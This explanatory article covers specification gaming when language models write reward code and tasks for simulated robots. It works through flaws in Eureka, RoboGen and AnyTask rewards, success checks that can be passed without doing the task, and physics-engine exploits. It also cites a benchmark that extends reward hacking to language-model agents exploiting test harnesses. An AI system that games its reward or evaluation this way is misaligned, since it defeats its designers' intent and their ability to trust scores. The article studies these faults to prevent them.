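# Specification gaming of machine-written rewards and generated tasks in robot simulation

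## How a language model sets a robot's objective in simulation

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a program scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to raise its scores. Roboticists often run this process in a physics simulator, software that computes how bodies move, collide and fall, because simulated practice is fast and simulated falls don't damage the robot. Human experts used to write the scoring program by hand, but since 2023 researchers have handed much of this work to large language models, which can turn a sentence such as "open the cabinet door" into working code. The robot learns to do whatever the code rewards, and sometimes it gets a high score in an unintended way. Researchers call this specification gaming.

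### Policies, rewards and shaping terms

The trained controller goes by the name of policy. A policy maps what the robot observes (joint angles, velocities, the position of an object) to an action, usually a command to each motor. After every action the simulator computes the next state of the scene, and the reward function, a short piece of code, returns a number. The return of one attempt is the sum of those numbers:

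$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy and the simulator both involve chance, so training aims to maximize the average return, written $J_R(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$ under a reward $R$, and uses no other signal.

Robots learn badly from a sparse reward, such as 1 when a cabinet door is open and 0 otherwise, because a robot that moves at random almost never opens the cabinet and so almost never receives a signal. Designers therefore add shaping terms, which reward partial progress. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows machine-written code of this kind for pushing a chair to a marked position. At every step, the code subtracts the distance between the robot's gripper and the chair. It adds a bonus of 2 while the gripper is within 0.1 of the chair and the chair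 leans less than 36 degrees, and it sets a penalty of 5 when the chair leans further. None of these three terms measures whether the chair has reached the mark.

Potential-based shaping rewards only the change in some quantity attached to each state (formally $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, for a function $\Phi$ of the state). A robot that approaches the chair and backs away again loses the reward it gained, and the best policy stays the same. Other shaping terms can change which policy is best, as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming*. In their example, a boat in the racing game Coast Runners received a reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to go round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. Machine-written rewards don't generally prevent this problem. Those in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) were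 heuristic and mostly not potential-based. A review, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), adds that each new shaping component gives the policy something else to exploit.

### The reward design problem

In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto distinguished the reward that an agent learns to maximise from the fitness by which a designer judges the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods that automate reward writing, states the problem that follows from this distinction as

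$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

From the inside out, the formula starts with $R$, one reward function from the set of candidates $\mathcal{R}$. $M$ is the environment, meaning the simulated robot, its objects and their physics. $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the training procedure, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. $F$ measures that policy's fitness. Suppose the task is to lift a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. $R$ might be the sum of separate rewards for reaching, lifting and holding, while $F$ might be the share of test attempts that end in a full two-second hold, so eight successes in ten give 0.8.

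Training is an inner search for a policy with a high return under $R$. Around it, the designer or a program searches for an $R$ whose policy scores well on $F$. The formula does not include what the designer wants, so this affects the result only as far as someone has built it into $F$ and $M$ or, when a language model writes $R$, into the sentence that describes the task.

The outer search is laborious because the only way to learn how good a reward is, in general, is to train a policy under it and look. In a 2023 survey, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the rewards they ended up with were sub-optimal. Singh, Lewis and Barto themselves searched exhaustively, over rewards that gave a value to each combination of a few features such as the agent's hunger and thirst. An early use of language models,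 by Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, kept the search space small in another way. Human engineers fixed a menu of reward terms, and the model filled in targets and weights:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from a target $\psi_i$, $n_i$ turns that gap into a penalty, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight. To make a robot dog stand on two feet, the model set targets of 0.7 metres for the torso height, 90 degrees for the pitch and 0.7 metres for the height of the front feet. A planner then computed the motion directly, without training a policy. The menu limits both the mistakes the model can make and the objectives it can set.

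### The Eureka loop

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, a description of the task and the part of the environment's source code that shows what the simulator can measure. It withholds the reference reward, which is the human-written reward that ships with the environment. GPT-4 then writes a Python function that computes a total reward and lists each component separately, without being limited to a preset menu of reward terms.

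Each round begins with 16 such functions, which the model writes independently of one another. Some crash, but at least one of the first 16 ran in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried. The system trains a policy with each working function, measures the policy's fitness $F$, and selects the function with the highest score. It sends that function back to the model with a reward reflection, a text summary of how the reward components and the fitness changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions. The prompt includes only the latest selected function and its statistics, so the model has no record of earlier rounds. After five rounds, the system outputs the best reward function it found. Each run trains up to 80 policies, and Ma and colleagues made five runs per environment.

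In one logged revision, the task was for a simulated five-fingered hand to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4's reward had a single term, for being close to the target, and the resulting policy reached a fitness of 9.29, measured in consecutive successes. GPT-4 rated that term adequate and added a penalty for fast rotation to encourage stable handling. The next policy scored 10.43.

Ma and colleagues reported that, across 29 environments and 10 kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards outperformed expert human rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The first figure seems to include ties. In their detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine tasks from one benchmark and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks from another, and 24 out of 29 is 83%. The comparison otherwise favoured the human rewards, since the training settings had been tuned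 to suit them. A larger concern is that Ma and colleagues used $F$ both to choose rewards during the search and to grade them in the results, so the 83% measures how well the loop raises $F$. They concede that $F$ "may not fully align with human intent".

Eureka is now a baseline for later methods. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reimplements 14 published methods and compares six of them under equal training budgets. REvolve, which evolves several populations of rewards in parallel, performed best overall, and two new methods assembled from simple parts then beat it or came close. The basic loop has changed less than its details. Nearly all these methods generate rewards, optionally screen them, train policies, evaluate the policies and select. They differ most in how they evaluate. Supervised methods such as Eureka use the benchmark's own fitness function, while unsupervised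 methods do not use it. RDA, an unsupervised method, uses a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) to rate, from still frames, how fully the robot completed the task.

### Where the written objective can part from the intended one

Several written specifications connect what a person wants to what the robot does, and any one of them can be wrong even when the others are right.

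The task text can be ambiguous or wrong. When Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, the trained robot lay the wrong way up, and a user had to add that its torso should face the other way. Ma and colleagues passed on task descriptions verbatim from a benchmark, including one for a task named DoorOpenInward that asks for an open door to be closed.

Reward code can misstate a clearly written aim. In the logged revision, GPT-4 added a rotation penalty that applies when the object's speed, $\omega$, exceeds 5. The penalty is $\exp(-10(\omega - 5))$, which is almost 1 just past the threshold but less than 0.01 at a speed of 5.5. It therefore shrinks as the object spins faster, the reverse of GPT-4's stated aim. The fitness rose anyway, so nothing in the loop would have flagged the error.

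Flaws in the simulator can make a sensible reward fail. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

The success check is the code that reads the simulator's state and determines whether the robot did the task. It often tests for much less than the task's text description. In one of Eureka's two-handed tasks, the described task is to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the check passes once the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out, so the benchmark score can be gamed too.

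A judge that works from pictures can assess only what the camera shows. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot trained to grasp an object using feedback from human evaluators. It learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

When a policy exploits $R$ in a way that lowers $F$, the search gives that reward a low score and drops it. When the exploit raises both $R$ and $F$, the search keeps the reward and builds the next round on it. Either outcome can result from an error in the task text or the simulator.

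### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of the roughly 60 cases they had collected by 2020, a robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but the reward was based on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot flipped the block over instead. They count the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the specification, along with the main reward. They blame such behaviour on the specification rather than the learning algorithm, so a better algorithm may find an exploit that a weaker one would have missed.

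They also admit that no objective test separates gaming from ingenuity. Flipping the block and Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts, were both unforeseen, but only Move 37 achieved what the designers wanted. Any claim that a robot gamed its objective therefore depends on a claim about what somebody intended.

Reward hacking is the case in which the thing exploited is the reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal treatment. Take a true reward and a proxy, with values $J_1$ and $J_2$. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

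$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

That is, moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable because, although it leaves out the kitchen, it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

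Safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions partly at random), any two rewards that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, and two such sums with different weights will always disagree about some change in behaviour. Practically every shaped reward is therefore hackable in this sense, but we can infer little from this about whether training will find the bad policy. Sometimes it does. In one earlier study that Skalse and colleagues review, optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

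Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition that is easier to use, because it compares the result with an ordinary way of behaving. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy $\tilde{r}$ that tracks the true reward $r$ under some reference policy is hackable if

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde{r}}) < J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

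The best policy for the proxy, $\pi^*_{\tilde{r}}$, then earns a lower true reward than the reference policy. In their driving example, average speed is a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated in typical human driving, but a policy that optimises speed can earn a lower true reward than the human drivers.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a work on language-model agents that use software tools, extends the term reward hacking to the exploitation of test harnesses and other evaluation machinery. In robot simulation, the narrower sense of exploiting the reward itself is more useful, because the reward and the success check are separate programs. A boat that circles to collect its shaping reward is hacking the reward. A robot that held the kettle beside the bucket and never poured would be gaming the success check, and its reward might have no flaw.

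### Gaming, failed learning and impossible tasks

A robot can fail to do what its designer wanted without gaming its objective. Xie and colleagues distinguish policies that fail to achieve their goal from policies that achieve it in unintended ways. A third case is an impossible task, which no policy could have completed.

| Case | Score as written | Could some policy do the intended task? | What needs to change |
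|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | High | Usually | The reward, check, judge, text or simulator at fault |
| Failed learning | Low | Yes | The training, or a reward that is easier to learn from |
| Impossible task | Low, unless an exploit exists | No | The scene, the goal or the robot |

Eureka's kettle task shows a clear failure of learning. Under the human-written reward, the policy succeeded 11% of the time, and in the training log that Ma and colleagues print, the count of consecutive successes never rose above 0.01. After one round of revision, GPT-4 produced a reward under which the policy succeeded 91% of the time, so the robot had been able to pass the success check all along. The success rate does not measure whether the robot poured any water.

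Shaping terms make it hard to tell gaming from failed learning, because a policy can collect them indefinitely without finishing the task. A robot that hovers beside a chair it is meant to push may have found the highest-scoring behaviour under its reward, or it may have got stuck before discovering that pushing scores higher. Calculating the total reward for pushing under the same reward function distinguishes the two cases. If pushing would score higher than hovering, training stopped short, but if it would score lower, the reward is wrong and longer training will only reinforce the hovering.

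It is hard to tell from the search results alone whether a task is impossible. If eighty rewards all end in zero fitness, the task may be impossible, but it may also just be difficult, or a faulty success check may never pass. One policy or hand-scripted controller that does the job is enough to prove that a task is possible, while proving that it is impossible takes an argument about the scene itself, for example that the object lies beyond the arm's reach. An impossible task can also lead to gaming, because when no legitimate attempt can score, the search can reward only policies that exploit a flaw.

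## Faults in reward code that a policy can exploit

Language models usually write a robot's reward as a weighted sum. For an arm that has to put a cube in a bin, the code typically amounts to something like this:

$$r_t = w_1 e^{-k d_t} + w_2 c_t + w_3 h_t + w_4 e^{-k b_t} - w_5 \lVert a_t \rVert^2 + B s_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance from the gripper to the cube at step $t$, and the exponential rises towards 1 as the gripper approaches the cube. The contact term $c_t$ is 1 while the gripper holds the cube, $h_t$ is the cube's height above the table, and $b_t$ is its distance from the bin. The fifth term penalizes effort using the square of the motor commands $a_t$. The success term $s_t$ is 1 when the cube is in the bin, which adds the bonus $B$. The model sets the weights, the bonus and the steepness $k$, normally before anyone has trained a policy on the task.

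Because the reward terms are added together, a high score on one can make up for a zero on another. The policy also collects most terms at every step, so a term's value depends on how long the robot can keep earning it as well as on its weight. Many faults come from a number that looks sensible for one step but unbalances the total reward over several hundred.

Checking that reward code runs doesn't reveal the faults a policy can exploit. Xie and colleagues cut the error rate of generated rewards from 10% to nearly zero by executing the code and returning the error messages to the model, but this catches only code that crashes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reproduces one real round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, in which the model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed verification. After a million steps of training under each, the best policy pressed the button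 in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that ordinary software usually comes with tests that a coding agent can rerun after every edit. A reward function has no such tests, and most of the evidence about it comes from training a policy.

### Partial progress that pays more than finishing

In a hypothetical episode of 500 steps, the code gives a reward of 0.8 for every step in which the cube is near the bin. Dropping the cube in gives a bonus of 10 and ends the episode. If the robot brings the cube to the bin at step 50 and holds it there until time runs out, its total reward is 450 × 0.8 = 360. If it drops the cube in at step 100, the total is only 50 × 0.8 + 10 = 50, because ending the episode early gives up 400 more steps of reward, worth 320.

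In general, finishing beats hovering only if

$$B > p\,(T - t_f)$$

where $p$ is the payment per step, $T$ the length of the episode and $t_f$ the step at which the robot finishes. In the example the bonus must exceed 0.8 × 400 = 320. A quicker robot needs an even larger one: if it could finish at step 60, the bonus would have to exceed 352. The reward therefore discourages finishing most strongly in the policies that are best at the task.

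The discount factor $\gamma$, which is set outside the reward code, also affects the result. With $\gamma = 0.99$, and counting from step 50, hovering is worth about 79, while finishing at step 100 with the bonus of 10 is worth about 38. A bonus of 79 would be enough to make finishing the better choice. With $\gamma$ below about 0.92, the bonus of 10 would be enough, because hovering forever would be worth less than 10. But at 0.92 a reward 50 steps away counts for less than 2% of its value, so the robot would have little reason to move toward the bin.

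The other setting is the rule for ending the episode. If the episode continued after success, and a cube in the bin still counted as near the bin, the robot that finished would earn 370 against the hoverer's 360, so the same reward code would no longer be faulty. Published work often leaves these settings out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a critique of rewards for self-driving cars, found that only one of its ten focus papers thoroughly described the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step length.

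A machine-written reward printed in *AnyTask* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same imbalance. In the AnyTask system, language models invent tabletop tasks and write the code for them, including rewards that a version of Eureka then refines. The printed reward is for stacking a softball on a large clamp. It adds 100 for every step in which the gripper holds the ball, and 10,000 for every step in which the ball is less than 0.05 metres from the clamp horizontally and more than 0.03 metres above it. Two shaping terms add at most 2 in total, and no term rewards releasing the ball.

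A robot that keeps holding the ball above the clamp therefore earns at least 10,100 per step, while one that sets it down and releases it earns about 10,000. If the episode ended at the first success, as in the bin example, gripping the ball anywhere for 100 steps would earn as much as stacking it. Gong and colleagues print this code as a sample of the system's output and don't describe a policy trained with it, so the exploit is inferred from the reward values, and nobody has reported observing it.

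The numbers probably came from the prompt, which includes a worked example for picking up an apple, with a reward of 100 for gripping it and 10,000 for lifting the gripped apple more than 0.3 metres. The robot should keep its grip to the end in that task, but gripping is only one stage of stacking. The model seems to have reused the gripping reward without accounting for when it should stop.

Comparing the total reward for finishing with the total for hovering can expose this fault before training. CARD, a method described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, automates a similar test. It stores attempts from earlier rounds and checks whether a new reward ranks the successful ones above the failures. The test can't begin until some attempt has succeeded, and it can't expose a bad behaviour that no stored attempt contains. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes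 a metric that compares a person's preferences between kinds of behaviour with the preferences that the reward implies, so the result depends on the quality of the person's stated preferences.

### A bonus collected again and again

A bonus for an event can cause a similar problem when the event can recur. Suppose the code gives a reward of 5 for each new grasp of the cube, to encourage the robot to pick it up. A robot that opens and closes its gripper every ten steps makes 45 grasps between step 50 and step 500 and collects 225, far more than the 10 for putting the cube in the bin. The boat that circled to hit the same green blocks exploited this fault.

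*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) described two earlier cases with hand-written rewards. A simulated soccer robot received a reward for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer, and learned to vibrate beside the ball to touch it as often as possible. A simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start.

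The obvious fix is to give each bonus only once, which requires a flag recording that the robot has received it. The reward then depends on the robot's history as well as the current state of the scene. Unless the policy can observe the flag, it will receive different rewards in situations with identical observations, which makes learning harder.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell solved both problems with potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the task's own reward at each step, for a potential $\Phi$ that the designer chooses. Over an episode of $T$ steps the shaping adds up to

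$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero when the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The starting state fixes that number before the robot has moved, so no policy can increase it, and the ranking of policies depends on the task's own reward alone.

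In the bin example, let $\Phi$ be 0.8 when the cube is near the bin and 0 elsewhere, and ignore discounting. The robot receives 0.8 when it arrives. Each step of hovering then gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the end of the episode takes the first 0.8 back. Hovering to step 500 now earns 0 in total instead of 360, while finishing earns the bonus of 10, so any positive bonus makes finishing the better choice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, hovering loses 0.008 a step. The grasping trick fails for the same reason, since a potential that rises when the gripper closes on the cube falls again when it opens.

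The designer has to set the potential to zero at the time limit as well as at success. Otherwise, a robot that hovers until the episode ends keeps its 0.8. That is harmless when the bonus is 10, but it could matter if the potential were large.

Conversely, Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if a shaping term depends only on the state, the action and the next state, and isn't of this form, it changes the best policy for at least one combination of environment and task reward. Such a term can still be harmless in a particular task, as the 0.8 was when the episode continued after success. But being sure of that requires knowing the task well, and a model writing code for a simulator it has never run usually lacks that knowledge.

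Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even when the task's own reward is wrong. If the code awards the final bonus for the wrong outcome, the shaped reward will train the robot to produce that outcome. The guarantee also doesn't cover the policy that a limited training run reaches, so a robot may still fail to discover that it should drop the object, although it would earn no reward for hovering in the meantime.

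Machine-written rewards mostly don't take this form, and prompts may be part of the reason. The worked example in AnyTask's prompt gives reward for being in a state, and a model that imitates it will write a reward that a policy can keep collecting without completing the task.

### A penalty that makes standing still optimal

Effort penalties can make doing nothing the best policy. Suppose the code gives a reward of 10 for a cube in the bin, gives nothing for partial progress, and subtracts 0.15 for each step of ordinary motion. A delivery that takes 100 steps then scores −5, so the robot does better by staying still and scoring 0. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, the delivery would score 5 and be the better choice. Whether the penalty is safe depends on how long the task takes, which whoever writes the code can only guess before some policy has solved it. A reward that works can become faulty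 if the cube is made heavier or the bin is moved farther away.

Even a movement penalty small enough to leave finishing worthwhile can stop a robot from learning the task. Early in training the robot moves mostly at random and almost never reaches the bin, so it is penalized for moving and rarely rewarded. It may learn to keep still before it has ever received the bonus. More exploration or a potential-based hint could fix this. Neither will help if standing still earns more total reward than finishing, because standing still is then the best policy, and potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

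When every reward term is a penalty, a policy can score higher by ending the episode early. For example, a walking robot might lose 2 points a step for its distance from a target speed, in an episode that stops if it falls. It would lose 300 points by staying upright and walking badly for 150 steps, but only 20 by falling at step 10. A fixed episode length removes this incentive, because the robot keeps losing points while it lies on the floor.

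### A term with the wrong sign

In *RoboGen*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose household tasks for a robot arm, set up the scenes and write the rewards. They inspected 155 of the generated manipulation tasks by hand and found 19 failures, 13 in the scenes and 6 in the rewards. Two of the faulty rewards encouraged the opposite of the task, unfolding the chair in "Fold Chair" and folding it in "Unfold Chair".

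GPT-4 had misread the chair's joint angle. A simulator stores the position of a hinge as an angle, and you can't tell from the number alone whether zero means folded or unfolded. GPT-4 assumed the opposite of the chair's convention, but the rest of its arithmetic was right. The same mistake spoiled some of RoboGen's scenes. In a task about opening a window, GPT-4 set both joint angles to zero, which meant the window was already open at the start. In another, the robot was supposed to unfold a pair of eyeglasses that was already unfolded.

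Wang and colleagues found the reversed chair rewards by reading them, and they don't describe training a robot on either one. Their pipeline, RoboGen, had no reliable way to detect the error by itself. For each stage that involves learning, it runs the learning algorithm eight times and starts the next stage from the end state with the highest reward. With a reversed reward, it would select the run in which the robot had unfolded the chair most completely. A revision loop like Eureka's would at least give a low fitness score, provided that whoever wrote the fitness function had read the joint correctly.

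A separate score tends to expose a reversed sign on the main term of a reward, because the robot then does the opposite of the task, but a small reversed term can go unnoticed from one round to the next. In the Eureka log, GPT-4 reversed the sign of a rotation penalty, but the penalty was a minor addition to a reward that otherwise worked, and fitness rose despite the error.

AnyTask's softball reward contains a related error. The success condition requires the ball to be within 0.05 metres of centre, but in one of the shaping terms the model treated that tolerance as the target. The term therefore reaches its maximum of 1 when the ball is 0.05 metres to one side of the clamp, just outside the success zone, and gives only 0.54 when the ball is directly over the clamp. The difference hardly matters next to a bonus of 10,000, but until the robot finds that bonus, the shaping terms guide it,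 and this one leads it to the spot where the ball is most likely to roll off.

### A missing condition

On pick-and-place tasks in AnyTask, policies trained with the system's version of Eureka exploited their reward by pushing the object to its destination instead of picking it up. Gong and colleagues mention this in one sentence, while explaining why other policies learned poorly from the resulting demonstrations, and they don't say how often it happened. They counted 73% of pick-and-place tasks as solved by this method, meaning a success rate above 10%, and some of those solutions may have been pushes.

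Gong and colleagues print a success check for another task of this type, and it suggests how a push could qualify. The task is to pick up some marbles and place them next to a skillet lid. The code requires the marbles to be within 0.15 metres of the lid and within 0.1 metres of its height, and the gripper to have let go of them. A robot that slid the marbles across the table would meet all three conditions. When the system asks the model for a reward, it includes this check and tells the model to use it as a reference, so the reward will probably omit whatever the check omits.

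Gong and colleagues wanted demonstrations of picking, from which a second policy could learn to control a real robot arm. Pushing the marbles does leave them beside the lid, which would be enough for some purposes, but it doesn't demonstrate picking.

Adding a reward term for lifting the marbles wouldn't necessarily solve this, because in a weighted sum a robot that pushes them still receives every other term. The final state alone also isn't enough to determine how the marbles got there, since carried and pushed marbles can end up in exactly the same place. The code has to record whether the robot ever lifted them, for example by storing their greatest height so far, and reward the placement only if it did.

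Two more of RoboGen's six faulty rewards were for tasks that depend on history in this way. One was for knocking on a door and the other for moving the robot's hands back and forth as if washing them. No single hand position counts as knocking, so a reward that measures distance from a target position will give a hand resting against the door at least as much reward as one that taps it. The other two faulty rewards were for delivering an object through a door and for correcting a clock. The code for the clock task would have crashed because it referred to a variable that didn't exist.

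A reward can also lack a condition because the user left it out of the request. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot told to open a cabinet. It can do so by pulling either the handle or the edge of the door, but pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot. In their chair-pushing example, the rule about keeping the chair upright matches a user's comment, "keep the chair standing", and isn't part of the original instruction. This fault is dangerous when the missing condition is a limit on force, because the robot is then free to press on a person with whatever force earns the most reward.

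Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, offered a general explanation for such faults. A designer makes sure that the reward works in the situations they have in mind, but the same reward may favour bad behaviour in a situation they didn't consider, such as a new kind of terrain. They proposed that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, interpret it in light of the situations it was written for, and act cautiously elsewhere. Their experiments suggested that this reduces the harm from a badly specified reward. The method requires a record of the situations the designer had in mind, and it isn't obvious what that record would contain for a reward that a model wrote from one sentence of instructions.

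### Do hand-written rewards have the same faults?

People make most of these mistakes too, and they design rewards in much the same way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports how researchers arrived at the rewards in eight publications. In all eight cases, they wrote a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Eureka's loop automates that procedure.

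In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards and found that the experts typically judged how good each state and action was on its own. A learning algorithm maximises the total reward over the episode, so a reward that ranks individual states and actions correctly can still favour the wrong behaviour. The cube that hovers beside the bin is an example, since being near the bin is better than being far from it. They also found that designers overfit by tuning a reward until it worked with one learning algorithm and one group of settings, and that the reward could then do badly with others.

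The sample reward code that prompts give to models also contains faults. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 three sample locomotion tasks with reward code. The sample for jumping backwards sets a target height of 5 metres for the robot's centre of mass during the first 30 steps and 0 for the rest of the episode. Because 0 is ground level and height has the largest weight in the reward, the robot scores higher after step 30 the closer it gets to lying flat. The code also penalises vertical speed, which a jump requires. The sample for walking to a ball computes a term for keeping the robot's side direction steady but leaves it out of the total.

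These errors do not always ruin the behaviour. When GPT-4 had such examples in its prompt and wrote a reward for jumping forward, a human evaluator who watched the videos judged every run a success. Established benchmarks also have exploitable rewards, including the reference rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a collection of simulated tasks for humanoid robots. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes scripted controllers that hop while facing backwards or rock in place, yet score about as well as the better of the trained policies.

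Machine-written rewards don't seem to have different kinds of faults from human-written ones, but a few of the causes differ. A person writing a reward for a folding chair can look at the chair in the simulator, whereas GPT-4 had only names and numbers and guessed the direction of the hinge. Wang and colleagues suggest showing the scene to a vision-language model, which would address this cause. Models also closely imitate the examples in their prompts, so a reward term that suits picking up an apple can reappear in a task where the robot has to let go, and one careless example may put the same fault in hundreds of rewards. A human designer who reuses old code runs the same risk on a smaller scale.

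It is harder to establish how often machine-written rewards contain faults. RoboGen reports a rate of six in 155, or about 4%, which is probably low for faults that a policy could exploit. The inspector judged whether each reward looked reasonable for its task, and the hovering reward would look reasonable to most readers, because its fault appears only when someone adds up the reward over an episode. RoboGen's tasks also left less room for such faults than most. GPT-4 split each task into short stages, and motion planning handled much of the reaching and grasping. A stage trained by reinforcement learning lasted only 100 steps, so hovering throughout it at 0.8 a step would earn 80.

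Even though Xie and colleagues tuned their training settings to suit rewards written by experts, their generated rewards trained policies about as well on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Any faults in those 13 rewards didn't keep the robots from succeeding. But success rates don't show how many of the rewards would still work with longer training or a stronger learning algorithm, and Booth and colleagues' finding about overfitting gives reason to expect that some wouldn't.

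People who write rewards by hand tend to know their code well, because they have adjusted it many times while watching the robot. A Eureka run can produce 80 rewards for a single task, and the person running it may read only the one selected. A careful reader would notice a reversed sign or a failure to require that the robot release the object. To notice that a policy could collect more reward by hovering near the goal than by finishing the task, the reader would also have to know the episode length, the discount factor and what happens after success, none of which has to appear in the reward function.

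## Behaviour that works only because of the simulator's physics

A reward with no fault in its code can still train the wrong behaviour if the simulator allows a motion that no real robot could perform. Suppose the reward is for lifting a cube, but the simulator throws the cube upwards whenever a finger wedges it against the table. The policy will learn to wedge the cube, even if the reward and the success check are both correct.

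### How a physics engine handles contact

The physics engine is the part of a simulator that computes motion. It divides time into short steps, typically between 0.5 and 5 milliseconds, and at each step it adds up the forces on every body and updates the body's velocity and position:

$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,\frac{F_t}{m}, \qquad x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,v_{t+h}$$

Here $h$ is the length of the step, $m$ the mass and $F_t$ the total force. The engine computes nothing between steps. An object moving at 5 metres per second covers 20 millimetres in a step of 1/250 of a second, so it can pass straight through a thin panel or end a step well inside a thick one.

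Real solid bodies barely overlap, so the engine has to push overlapping simulated bodies apart. The simplest method treats the overlap as a compressed spring, with a force of $kd$ for a stiffness $k$ and a depth $d$. A real body loses speed as it compresses a surface and can get back no more energy than it put in. A simulated body can reach depth $d$ in one time step without slowing down, and the spring then releases energy that the body never put in.

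A simulated 0.1 kg cube hits a table at 2 metres per second, with a contact stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, a time step of 4 milliseconds, and no damping or gravity. If one step ends with the cube just touching the table, the next puts it 8 millimetres inside. The contact spring then pushes for two steps, and the cube leaves at 2.48 metres per second, with 54% more kinetic energy than before impact. If the step before contact instead ends with the cube 4 millimetres above the table, the cube leaves at 1.84 metres per second and loses energy. The gain therefore depends on timing, which a policy can learn over millions of attempts. With a time step of 0.4 milliseconds, the gain can't exceed 0.4%.

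Working engines add damping and calculate contact forces more carefully than this, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Many also limit how fast overlapping bodies can separate. This prevents explosions but lets the bodies overlap for longer.

Optimisers found flaws in simulators long before language models wrote rewards. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who breed simulated creatures and programs by keeping the best of each generation. Some creatures sank into the floor between time steps and used the resulting push to move. A program for braking landing aircraft produced forces so large that their values overflowed and the simulator recorded them as zero, which earned a perfect score.

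The best-known case in reinforcement learning is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which Bowen Baker and colleagues published in 2019. The hiders learned to push ramps through the walls and out of the arena, and the seekers learned to run a ramp at a wall at an angle that launched them into the air. People had written the reward, a simple one based on whether the seekers could see the hiders.

### Friction, motors and starting states

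The friction force between two surfaces can be at most $\mu$ times the force pressing them together. Some engines apply this limit separately along two perpendicular directions because the calculation is easier. Along the diagonal, friction can then reach $\sqrt{2}$ times the correct limit, about 41% too much, so a gripper may hold an object at one angle and drop it at another. Engines also often smooth the switch between sticking and sliding, so a held object may creep slowly instead of staying still.

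A robot can move an object without grasping it by vibrating its hand. The hand rests on a box and moves forward slowly, carrying the box with it by friction, then jerks back so fast that the box slips and stays behind. This is physically possible, and factories use the same principle to feed small parts along a track. It becomes an exploit when it relies on an error in the friction model or on a simulated motor that reverses faster than any real one.

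Simulated motors are often too good. A common model computes the torque of a joint as

$$\tau = k_p\,(q^* - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

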